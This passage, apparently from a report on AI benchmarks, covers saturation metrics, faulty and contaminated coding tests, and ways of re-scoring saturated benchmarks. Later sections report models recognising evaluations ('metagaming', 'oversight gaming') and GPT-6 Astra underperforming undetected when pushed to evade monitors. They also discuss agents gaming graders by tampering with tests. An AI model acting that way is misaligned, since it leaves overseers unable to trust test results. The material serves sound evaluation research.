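SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n],

where s₁ and s₅ are the two models' scores as fractions and n is the number of tasks. The usual formula divides by n. Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of n, which they call the effective sample size. The index S follows in two more steps:

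R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE and S = exp(−R²).

If the two models tie, R is 0 and S is 1. If the gap is as large as its standard error, S is 0.37. If the gap is 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance, S is about 0.02.

Suppose the best model scores 90 percent on 500 tasks and the fifth scores 88. The effective sample size is √500, or about 22.4. The standard error is √[(0.09 + 0.1056)/22.4], or about 9.4 points, so R is 2/9.4 = 0.21 and S is 0.96. With the same scores but a sample size of 500, the standard error falls to 2.0 points, R rises to 1.01 and S drops to 0.36.

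Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very low when the index is below 0.01, low from 0.01 to 0.3, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, high from 0.7 to 0.9, and very high from 0.9 upwards. The next table shows their results for five benchmarks and what the index would be if every task counted.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Gap between first and fifth | Published S | S with all tasks counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
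| LiveBench (regularly updated questions) | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | Below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | Below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | Below 0.001 |

They chose the square root because benchmarks range from a few dozen tasks to several hundred thousand. With the full n, the largest benchmarks would have tiny standard errors, and almost any gap would count as a real difference. This concern is partly justified, because related tasks and differences in prompts and harnesses make scores less certain than the full n suggests. But the square root is a very strong correction. It would count MGSM's 2,500 questions as 50 independent ones, whereas the correlation that Miller measured implies about 700.

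This correction greatly changes the result for Humanity's Last Exam. With all 2,500 questions counted, the gap of 11.4 points is almost nine standard errors. With the index's corrected standard error, it is only 1.23, so the five best models are statistically indistinguishable by the paper's own test. Yet Akhtar and colleagues reasonably describe the benchmark as one that still separates models well.

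### What the index does with the ceiling

The index measures only one of the two conditions in the definition of saturation. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as their estimate of the ceiling, so the best model always counts as being at the ceiling, whatever its score. A high index can therefore mean saturation or stagnation. LiveBench has the highest index in the table above, but its best models scored only about 79 percent, so Akhtar and colleagues describe its state as stagnation.

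The formula gives odd results for the two FrontierMath benchmarks. On the Erdős problems, the best model solved two out of 68 and the fifth solved none, so S is about 0.78, which counts as high saturation even though the best model fails 97 percent of the problems. On Tier 4, with the five scores in OpenAI's announcement and 41 problems, S is about 0.18, which counts as low, even though Epoch had just declared Tier 4 saturated.

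Both judgments about Tier 4 are defensible because they concern different uses of the benchmark. The index shows that someone choosing among those five models could still learn something from it. Epoch wanted to measure progress at the frontier, and the benchmark has only one problem left for that purpose. Evaluators should report the best score alongside the index, because a high index suggests saturation when the best score is 98 percent but a test that is still too hard when it is 3 percent.

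The index also leaves out information that evaluators often have. It treats the models' results as independent, although comparing them task by task can detect smaller differences. It also uses only the first and fifth scores, so one exceptional model can make a benchmark look unsaturated even if the next four are tied.

### Sixty benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 benchmarks to find out which kinds saturate. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports published by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks with clear scoring, public documentation and reasonably current leaderboards, and required those from developers' reports to appear in at least five reports. They added two more from a search of highly cited papers, then others to fill gaps, such as a shortage of multilingual benchmarks.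 Twenty-three researchers recorded the properties of each benchmark, and a second person reviewed every entry.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers count as high or very high saturation, and 14 of these were at 0.9 or above. The researchers then tested whether saturation depended on a benchmark's age, size, popularity or design.

| Property | Benchmarks compared | Result |
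|---|---|---|
| Age | Under 24 months and over 60 months | 42.9 percent of the younger and 54.5 percent of the older were saturated; the trend was not significant |
| Size | All 60 | Larger benchmarks had a lower index |
| Popularity | By citations and use in developers' reports | No significant link after allowing for age |
| Privacy | 56 public, 4 private | No meaningful difference |
| Answer format | 28 closed (such as multiple choice), 31 open | No meaningful difference |
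| Language | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only ones were more often saturated, but averaged 48.9 months old against 32.9 |
| Curation | Experts, crowdworkers, synthetic data | Expert-made ones were less saturated at similar ages, but the groups differed in age |
| Templates | 14 built from templates, 46 not | No significant difference |
| Known faults | 40 with, 20 without | Those with faults were more often saturated, but averaged 51.5 months old against 30.9 |

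In a regression that included all these properties, a benchmark's age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Akhtar and colleagues interpret this to mean that developers keep optimising their models for a fixed target, which pushes the scores together, and that small test sets are too imprecise to reveal the remaining differences. They acknowledge that they can't identify the cause from their data.

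### How well the findings hold up

The count of 29 depends heavily on using the square root of the number of tasks. When the researchers used the full number instead, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3 percent) stayed in the same category. Counting more tasks makes the standard error smaller and can only lower S, so the other 49 all moved to a less saturated category. Most moved by one step, and some of the 29 may still have been highly saturated. Comparing the first model with the third instead of the fifth also changed the category of about half the benchmarks.

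The order of the benchmarks was much more stable. The rank correlation between the original index and each of these two variants was 0.92, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. The study is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than of what share have stopped being useful, because the "nearly half" figure depends on the counting method.

The result for benchmark size follows partly from the formula, which includes the number of tasks, n. Suppose two benchmarks have identical top scores, but one has four times as many tasks. Its effective sample size is twice as large, which doubles R² and therefore squares S. An index of 0.80 becomes 0.64, and the benchmark moves from high to moderate saturation although the models' scores are no further apart. Larger tests can detect smaller differences because their standard errors are smaller, so the study would have found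 some effect of size even if the number of tasks had no influence on the scores. Finding out whether designers of large benchmarks also write tasks that keep models further apart would require comparing the score gaps directly.

Akhtar and Reuel's evidence against private test sets is weaker than their slides suggest. The slides list private test sets first among the safeguards that don't prevent saturation, but only four of the benchmarks in the study were private. If every benchmark had a 29 in 60 chance of being saturated, there would be about a 7 percent chance that none of those four were. So even if none had been saturated, the difference wouldn't have been statistically significant at the usual level. The study therefore gives designers no good reason to publish their answers. Its results are still consistent with the view that secrecy alone isn't enough. Tier 4 is a clear example,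 since models reached its ceiling in fourteen months although nearly all its problems were private.

The evidence that saturation rates increase with age is also weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The average index was 0.51 for the youngest benchmarks, 0.52 for the middle group and 0.60 for the oldest, and the trend was not significant. Age became a consistent predictor in the regression, which explains 88 percent of the variation in the index. That percentage is less impressive than it sounds, because the model has many terms for only 60 benchmarks and one of its inputs, size, is part of the quantity it predicts. The selection of benchmarks may also have hidden a stronger effect, since an old benchmark that saturated early is less likely to have a current leaderboard. An age effect is plausible, but comparing different benchmarks at a single point in time is a poor way to measure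 it. Following the same benchmarks over several years, as Akhtar and colleagues recommend, would be better.

The claim about expert curation has a similar problem. In the abstract, the researchers say that expert curation makes benchmarks more resilient, but in the discussion they warn that age remains a confounding factor. Crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, so they had more time to saturate. The researchers found less saturation among expert-made benchmarks of comparable age, but dividing 60 benchmarks by both age and curation leaves few in each group. They cited ARC-AGI as one example of lasting resistance to saturation, but by September 2026 the five models in OpenAI's announcement scored 97.5 percent or more on its first version and between 89.2 and 95.0 percent on its second.

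All the results also depend on which models the leaderboards include. Many leaderboards omit new models, and developers may report only favourable scores. If the five models on a leaderboard come from different years, their scores may be far apart even though the best current models would tie.

The null results on format, language and templates are useful to designers mainly as a warning against easy solutions. Replacing multiple-choice questions with open ones may improve a benchmark in other ways, but the study found no evidence that it delays saturation. This is one of the study's fairer comparisons because the 28 closed and 31 open benchmarks were of similar age, but a moderate difference could still go undetected with only 59 benchmarks.

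### When saturation is good news

Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation near the ceiling as a sign that models have mastered the task, if the benchmark is a valid test of a clearly defined ability. For example, suppose an airline finds that five agents each handle 99 percent of a large and realistic set of refund requests correctly. The airline can no longer use the test to rank the agents, but it has learned that all five handle refunds well and can choose the cheapest or the fastest.

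Whether 99 percent is enough depends on how serious the remaining failures are. Two agents that each fail one request in a hundred have the same score, but one may ask an unnecessary question while the other pays the wrong person. In a test of dangerous abilities, a perfect score is a cause for concern. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.

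Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation most harmful when a benchmark already has known validity problems, because high scores then create false confidence that models have the ability in question. They think fixed lists of benchmarks in regulation are especially vulnerable, since regulators often can't update them as fast as models improve. A rule based on such a list could keep requiring a test that every leading model passes, even if the test never measured the intended ability.

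## When a high score does not show mastery

SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of AI programming for about 18 months. The best models were passing about 81 percent of its tasks in February 2026, when OpenAI, which had helped create the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI had found that many of the tests were faulty and that models had been trained on some of the answers.

### The rise and withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

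The original SWE-bench came out in 2023 with problems from 12 public Python projects. The model gets the problem report and the code as it was before the fix, but not the tests that will check its solution.

OpenAI suspected that faulty tasks in SWE-bench made models look worse than they were, so it had 93 software developers check 1,699 of them (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Three developers rated each task for vague instructions and for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three saw a severe fault, which removed 68.3 percent of the tasks checked. In one rejected task, the hidden test required a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

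OpenAI kept 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks. GPT-4o passed 33.2 percent of them, compared with 16 percent of the original benchmark. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as would be expected if faulty tasks had lowered the original scores. OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the tasks.

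The best score on SWE-bench Verified reached 74.9 percent in 2025 but rose only to 80.9 percent over the next six months. To find out why progress had slowed, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4 percent of the audited tasks had serious faults. In 35.5 percent, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8 percent, the tests covered requirements missing from the task description. In one case, the original fix had solved three reported problems and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one. The other 5.1 percent had various faults.

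The 59.4 percent applies only to the tasks in OpenAI's audit, which were ones that o3 tended to fail. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4 percent of the full set if all the others are sound. Epoch AI had earlier been confident that only 5 to 10 percent were flawed, partly because of the 2024 screening. OpenAI's selection of tasks also made its audit a poor way to find lenient tests, which the SWE-ABS study found in large numbers.

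OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of those tasks are broken. In an example from The Decoder, the instructions specified one space, but the hidden test required two.

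### Scores that are too good

Faulty tasks can help reveal contamination, because a model that scores too well on them may have seen the answers. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that about 6.5 percent of MMLU questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93 percent without cheating. A model that solved every sound task in SWE-bench Verified but failed the 82 faulty ones would score 83.6 percent. Claude Fable 5 scored 95 percent in June 2026, according to the results behind Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. It failed only 25 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones.

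This doesn't prove that the model remembered the answers. A good programmer might guess a function's name from the project's conventions, or notice and fix the two problems that the task left out. But OpenAI found more direct evidence of remembering in its own GPT-5.2, which passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the Django web toolkit, had hidden tests for a setting called `edit_only`, which the task didn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had introduced this setting in about version 4.1.

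OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the answers, so another model checked that it didn't give too much away. Given a fragment of one task description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the original fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote out details of a task and its fix when given only the task's ID. These examples show that models from all three developers had been trained on some of the material. OpenAI didn't publish how often this happened, so the examples don't show how much it raised the models' scores.

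### From exact copies to related material

The simplest form of contamination is an exact copy of a test item in the training data. Developers try to remove such copies by searching for long strings of text that also appear in the test. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, checked the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish. One of the datasets contained at least 49.5 percent of the questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the developers also reported results. The developers have since corrected the mistake.

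An exact search can miss a copy in which a few words have changed. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a search tool that tolerates such changes and lists 36 examples that only the tolerant search flagged. A paraphrase may share no long string with the original. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, however different the wording. They found semantic duplicates for 76 percent of the problems in the CodeForces programming test and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. They also tested the filters that several developers use, and no single filter removed more than 6.5 percent of these duplicates.

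Training material can raise a model's score even if it doesn't copy the test questions in any form. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists solution fragments, discussion records and synthetic data among the things that may remain after a developer has deleted the questions themselves. The Django release notes are another example. Private test sets offer little protection against this kind of material, which may be one reason Akhtar and colleagues didn't find that keeping test sets private delays saturation.

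The line between contamination and ordinary learning is hard to draw. One of the MBPP exercises asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate in the training data is another function that does this. Any programming course might include the same exercise. The figure of 100 percent also depends on an AI judge that wrongly labelled up to 5.5 percent of non-duplicates as duplicates in a hand-checked sample. With hundreds of candidates per exercise, some false matches are likely, although a second model rechecked the matches.

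The researchers' training experiments are more informative. They trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half the model had never seen. Accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points when only 4 in 10,000 training examples were duplicates, which is the researchers' estimate of the natural rate. Training on texts that were only similar in topic had almost no effect. Accuracy didn't improve on a related set of detective puzzles, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on those, so they may have been too hard to reveal a gain.

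If this result holds more widely, evaluators can't fully correct a score by deleting the contaminated items, because the advantage spreads to the items they keep. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a paper on a newer programming benchmark, reports that Anthropic screened three versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorisation and excluded the flagged problems from its main results for Claude Opus 4.7.

### Why detection is uncertain

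Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to infer contamination from a model's behaviour. One method is to compare the model's solution with the original. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *BenchChecker* that this can mislead, because a model may work out the same fix from the problem description, or may remember the idea and write it differently. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) treats identical answers in separate sessions as a sign of memory, but these are also ambiguous if a bug has only one obvious fix. The same paper cites a study in which models named the right file up to 76 percent of the time on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53 percent of the time outside it, which shows how well a model can do without having seen the particular task.

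Other methods measure how confident a model is in each word, since it is usually more confident about text it has seen. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained models on test questions with worked solutions and tested ten detectors on those models. Some detectors worked at first, but the signals weakened after a short period of reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for correct answers, while the inflated scores remained. When the contaminated training came last, most detectors did little better than guessing, because the models had also become more confident on similar questions they hadn't seen. Developers can also contaminate a model during reinforcement learning, and *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that existing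 detectors don't work in that case because this kind of training has a different objective.

Evaluators can instead change the familiar parts of a test and see whether the score falls. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, renamed the files and functions in SWE-bench Verified projects, reordered the code, rewrote parts of it and reworded the problem descriptions, without changing what the programs did. Pass rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across four models. Renaming had the largest effect, while rewording the descriptions lowered pass rates by at most two points. The researchers tested the model with the 14.4-point fall only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so that figure probably overstates the effect on the whole benchmark.

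The new names may also have made the tasks harder. For example, Django's `QuerySet`, which represents a database query, could become `LedgerSuite`, which would mislead a programmer who had never seen Django. To check this, Chen and colleagues made the same changes to 110 tasks that were newer than one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini. It passed 19 of them (17.3 percent) with or without the changes. This supports their explanation, but the model had lost only about a quarter of its passes on the old tasks. Chance could easily hide a similar loss here, which would be four or five passes.

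Wu and colleagues looked for evidence of contamination outside the model's answers. They first tested whether a model could complete unusual lines of code from a project, which would suggest that it had trained on the project. They then checked whether the fix was already in the project's code at the model's training cutoff date. If both were true, they counted the task as contaminated. The method was fairly accurate on three models with known training data. When they removed the contaminated tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the ten leading systems' pass rates on one-to-four-hour tasks fell by more than 20 percent of their original values. But the benchmark has only 45 tasks that take longer than an hour, and the filter removes many of them, so this result is based on few tasks.

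The loss from removing contaminated tasks shrank from 40 percent in 2023 to 5 percent in 2025. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that newer models generalise better, but OpenAI believes that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect exposure to the answers. Both may be right, because a strong model can solve most of the sound tasks without memorised answers, so exposure adds little to its average. But gains above about 84 percent have to come from the faulty tasks, where knowing the original fix is especially useful.

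### Contamination, familiar formats and gamed graders

Contamination is one of several ways a model can score well without the ability a test is meant to measure. A developer may train a model on thousands of tasks that resemble a benchmark's without including any from the test itself. A model may also find a way to satisfy the grader without completing the task.

| Explanation | What happens | A sign to look for |
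|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The model has trained on test items or close versions of them | It supplies a detail that neither the task nor the code contains |
| Optimisation for a familiar format | The model has practised the style of the test | It does well on new tasks in that style, but not when the same skill is needed in another form |
| Gaming the grader | The model finds a way to pass without doing the work | The transcript shows it tampering with the tests or taking a shortcut, and an independent check rejects the result |

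Suppose the airline's agent has practised on thousands of simulated calls and handles new simulated customers well, but gets confused when a real customer speaks in half-sentences. Testing it on recordings of real calls would reveal this problem. If the agent instead marks refunds as paid without sending any money, the airline needs a better grader.

These signs can overlap. In the MuSR experiment, contamination produced the pattern expected from practice with a familiar format. When an independent check rejects a solution, the agent may have made an honest mistake that the first tests missed, so the evaluator has to read the transcript before calling it gaming.

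### Tests that a model recognises

A model may recognise that it is being tested even if it has never seen the task, for example because the situation is implausible. This usually matters less for a capability test, because the model still has to solve the problems. A propensity test measures what the model chooses to do, and that choice may change if it suspects a test. If an airline's agent leaves customers' private data alone only because it suspects a test, it will pass, but the airline won't know how it behaves in ordinary use.

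OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls it "metagaming" when a model goes beyond doing the task and reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. In "oversight gaming", the model also acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. OpenAI measures metagaming only when the model writes it down, so unwritten cases go uncounted. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1 percent of samples at high reasoning effort. This figure doesn't show how often Astra behaved differently, which is much harder to measure.

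The system card also reports a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal programming tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misbehaviour. If Astra was also better at recognising tests, some of this improvement may not carry over to real use. OpenAI acknowledges that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability, and lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its results.

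Capability tests have a similar weakness if a model has a reason to do badly. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected. Because OpenAI prompted this behaviour, the result isn't evidence that Astra underperforms deliberately on its own. But it makes failure on a rule-out evaluation weaker evidence that a model lacks the capability being tested.

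### Safety tests that models have outgrown

Models now pass many tests of hacking skill, so these tests can no longer serve as rule-out evaluations. Claude Mythos Preview had saturated nearly all cybersecurity benchmarks by April 2026, according to *Section 3*, a reader's summary of the cyber section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, Constantin (2026) reports that a security company founder said his agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

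Even GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench doesn't prove that it is dangerous in the real world. The test supplies known software flaws, whereas a real attacker may first have to find one and then use it on a defended system without being noticed. The model may also have read about the old flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test from flaws that were no more than about three months old. The table compares Astra with its predecessor on both versions and on three other tests, including a suite of 226 challenges from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

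| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (known flaws) | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026 flaws) | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym (known flaws) | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench (working out what a program does without its source code) | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| FrontierCyber (challenges on real systems) | 15% | 38% |

Both models did much worse on the recent flaws. Familiarity with the older ones may explain part of the difference, but the recent flaws may also have been harder to exploit. Either way, OpenAI could not rule out the ability, because Astra still succeeded on 39 percent and discovered two previously unknown flaws during the test. The new version also separates the models far better than the old one.

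Astra was the first OpenAI model that the company classified as having reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability. OpenAI defines this level by what a model can do to real, well-defended systems, so a benchmark score alone cannot determine the classification. Experts who tested Astra without its usual safeguards found that it could use previously unknown flaws to run its own code in hardened web browsers. This finding is much stronger evidence of danger than a perfect score on ExploitBench. OpenAI therefore based its case for releasing the model on restrictions and monitoring.

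Tests of good behaviour saturate too. OpenAI dropped two tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document to try to take control of an agent, because recent models had saturated them. On a newer test, Astra resisted 99.79 percent of the attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23 percent. The scores differ by less than four points, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 18 times as often. For an agent that reads thousands of web pages a day, the failure rate is more useful than the score, though it applies only to the kinds of attack in the test.

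A developer can also compare a new model with one it has already assessed. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 reported that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had rated as a very low alignment risk, and that it showed no new worrying tendencies. This comparison is a reasonable way to avoid relying on saturated tests, but its conclusion depends on the earlier assessment being accurate. Later that year, in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

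## Measuring models that have outgrown a benchmark

After agents began to solve nearly all of CORE-Bench, which tests whether they can reproduce scientific results, some of its makers studied what it could still measure. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) searched the agents' logs and found 15 errors in the tasks, as well as 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts, such as copying a result left in the files. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to encounter these faults. The researchers corrected or removed the affected tasks and added ten new ones, leaving 39 tasks. The best agent scored 100 percent on this version and the next four all scored 97.4 percent, so the repairs made the benchmark more valid but didn't separate the leading agents. The leaders also tied on 19 further tasks, most of them from new fields such as physics and engineering.

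The repaired tasks did reveal other differences. GPT-5.4 passed 95 percent of them with the Codex CLI harness and 51 percent with CORE-Agent. In repeated runs, five agents passed 93 percent of the time on average but reported an average confidence of 32 percent. Their confidence ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, so a scientist couldn't use them to decide which results to check. Nadgir and colleagues therefore object to retiring a benchmark as soon as accuracy levels off. Their advice suits someone choosing an agent for this kind of work, but measuring how much better the next model is requires a different approach.

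| Remedy | What it restores | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| More tasks or trials | Precision | Four times as many tasks to halve the error |
| Harder tasks | Room for scores to rise | Expert time; weaker models all score near zero |
| Refreshed tasks | Protection against memorised answers | Constant writing; a break in the trend |
| Finer scores | Differences between runs that all pass | A strong reference solution; few tasks produce a suitable quantity |
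| Linked scales | Comparisons across benchmarks and years | The assumption that one number describes a model's ability |
| Studies of real work | Evidence of practical use | Participants' time, and access to companies that may keep the evidence secret |

### More, harder and newer tasks

Adding tasks works well when the gap between models is moderate. Under the earlier assumptions for two models near 80 percent, detecting a true gap of 2 points takes about 3,100 tasks. Neighbouring agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard are typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, and detecting even a 0.4-point gap would take about 78,000 tasks. That is too many to write, and a difference so small would hardly matter to a user.

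Harder tasks give scores room to rise. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best models score between 0.1 and 10 percent when a benchmark is released, and considers a benchmark dead if the top model already scores 80 percent. It also cites Ofir Press, a creator of SWE-bench, who suggests questions so hard that a model three times as good as today's would still score zero. Such a benchmark should last longer, but at first its scores barely distinguish one model from another. On 100 tasks, a model that scores 1 percent has solved one task, and a model that scored zero might do the same on the next run. At 0.1 percent, the benchmark would need about 1,000 tasks for the best model to solve even one on average.

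Refreshed benchmarks replace some or all of their tasks at intervals. Akhtar and colleagues recommend periodic updates or rotating hidden subsets, because models are less likely to have trained on new tasks. But new tasks don't necessarily distinguish strong models from one another. LiveBench updates its questions regularly, but its saturation index was still 0.99.

Refreshing a benchmark can also change the trend it is meant to continue. When METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, its time horizon estimate fell by 57 percent for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55 percent for GPT-5. The estimated doubling time of horizons since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although both figures were based on mostly the same models. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. It re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer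 available. The expansion did make estimates for the strongest models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

Developers also often change how they evaluate agents from one flagship model to the next. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) compared 57 reports on flagship models from seven companies. Only about a third of the agent results in a report used the same benchmark, version, subset and harness as the company's report on its previous flagship.

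### Ties among the leading agents

Dong, Zhan and Hu argue that benchmarks often saturate because of how they are scored, even though their tasks could still distinguish between models. They reanalysed published runs from eight benchmarks and sorted the agents into tiers. The top agent leads the first tier, which continues down the ranking until an agent does significantly worse than the leader. That agent then leads the next tier. The significance test corrects for the number of comparisons.

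In September 2024, the top ten scores on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points and fell into three tiers. Two years later, the top ten spanned 3.6 points and formed a single tier, with no statistically significant difference between any two. The test had an 80 percent chance of detecting a 6.3-point gap, but the largest gap between adjacent scores was 1.4 points. The top ten scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 also formed a single tier.

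The agents hadn't reached a ceiling on SWE-bench Verified, since the ten together solved 91 percent of the tasks and each alone solved fewer. Claude Fable 5 scored 95 percent in Anthropic's own tests, so it can't have been among the ten. The tie therefore applies to agents on the public leaderboard, and a stronger model could still stand out.

The next step was to correct the verdicts on the top 30 agents, using the stricter tests from the SWE-ABS study. These tests rejected 17.7 percent of the median agent's passes, with a range of 10.8 to 23.2 percent across agents. The correction reduced the number of agents statistically tied for first place from 23 to five, so better tests did help to identify the leading group.

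The stricter tests didn't reliably order neighbouring agents. The correction reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had different scores, but randomly deleting the same share of passes reversed about as many. No neighbouring pair became significantly different. An evaluator can therefore say that five agents lead, but shouldn't tell a buyer that the third is better than the fourth. The researchers treated the stricter tests as correct and had no data on how often each agent's good solutions had failed, so they could only simulate those errors. The simulated errors separated neighbours in at most 9 percent of simulations.

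### What a pass mark throws away

ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests in which entrants search for the best solution they can find to an optimisation problem. Its official contest scores separate the top ten of 145 models into three tiers. Dong, Zhan and Hu rescored the same runs as pass or fail, with the median human's score as the pass mark. Five models then passed 39 of the 40 problems, and all ten fell into one tier. Nearly half the runs had beaten the median human, but pass/fail scoring doesn't show by how much.

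Raising the pass mark only partly helped. When a model had to match the contest winner to pass, the best models released after 2025 formed two tiers, but 89 percent of the earlier models scored zero on every problem. A pass mark chosen to separate the earlier models put the top ten later models back into one tier. A single pass mark distinguishes models only within a narrow range of ability. Using six pass marks per problem separated the later models into three tiers, and a continuous score works like a very large number of pass marks.

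Dong, Zhan and Hu therefore propose a graded score for each task:

s = G × min(3, max(0, log(J/B) / log(R/B))).

J is the quantity the task measures, such as speedup or runtime. B is a baseline, R is the result of a strong reference solution, and G is 1 if the work passes a validity check and 0 if it doesn't. A run at the baseline scores 0, and a run that matches the reference scores 1. With a baseline speedup of 1 and a reference of 2, a speedup of 4 scores log 4 / log 2 = 2. A speedup of 8 scores 3, and so does 16, because scores are capped at 3. A program slower than the baseline scores 0, as does a fast program that gives wrong answers.

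A logarithmic score gives a speedup the same total credit whether it is made in one step or several. Doubling a program's speed and then tripling it should earn as much as making it six times as fast at once. If the credit also mustn't depend on whether runtime is measured in seconds or minutes, the logarithm is the only continuous function that works, apart from a scale factor. The logarithm also limits the influence of extreme results. On ALE-Bench, the top 5 percent of tasks contributed 79 percent of the total under a linear score, compared with 11 percent under the logarithmic score.

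The cap prevents one odd task from deciding the result. In one SWE-fficiency task, which asks an agent to speed up existing software, the expert's solution was only 1.001 times as fast as the original. Without a cap, doubling the speed would score log 2 / log 1.001, or about 693. The cap reduces this to 3, but a speedup of only 1.004 would also get the maximum score. The researchers therefore also exclude tasks whose reference solution barely beats the baseline.

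### Where the graded score helps

The benefit depends on whether many runs already beat the reference. The last three columns show how many tiers the top ten models form when the same runs are scored in three ways. For SWE-fficiency, the columns cover all seven models.

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Pass or fail | Partial credit up to the reference | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
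| ALE-Bench (optimisation contests) | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (faster numerical programs) | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (faster software) | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning contests) | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR's tasks | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | – |

On ALE-Bench, the graded score restores the tiers that the pass mark removed. On MLE-bench, it separates the models less well than pass or fail because a few extreme results add noise. METR's published scores are capped at the reference, so nobody can calculate a graded score from them. The case for using the graded score to address saturation therefore rests mainly on ALE-Bench. The researchers had to reconstruct the release dates of 63 later models on that benchmark, but they found the same number of tiers with the 32 later models whose dates they could verify.

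Most agent tasks don't measure a quantity that could be used to score models beyond full marks. In 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, the test calculates a number, such as the runtime of a database query, and compares it with a threshold. Samples of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 30 from OSWorld-Verified and 20 from τ²-bench contained no such tests. An airline booking, for example, is either right or wrong. GDPval's presentations and reports don't provide a suitable quantity either.

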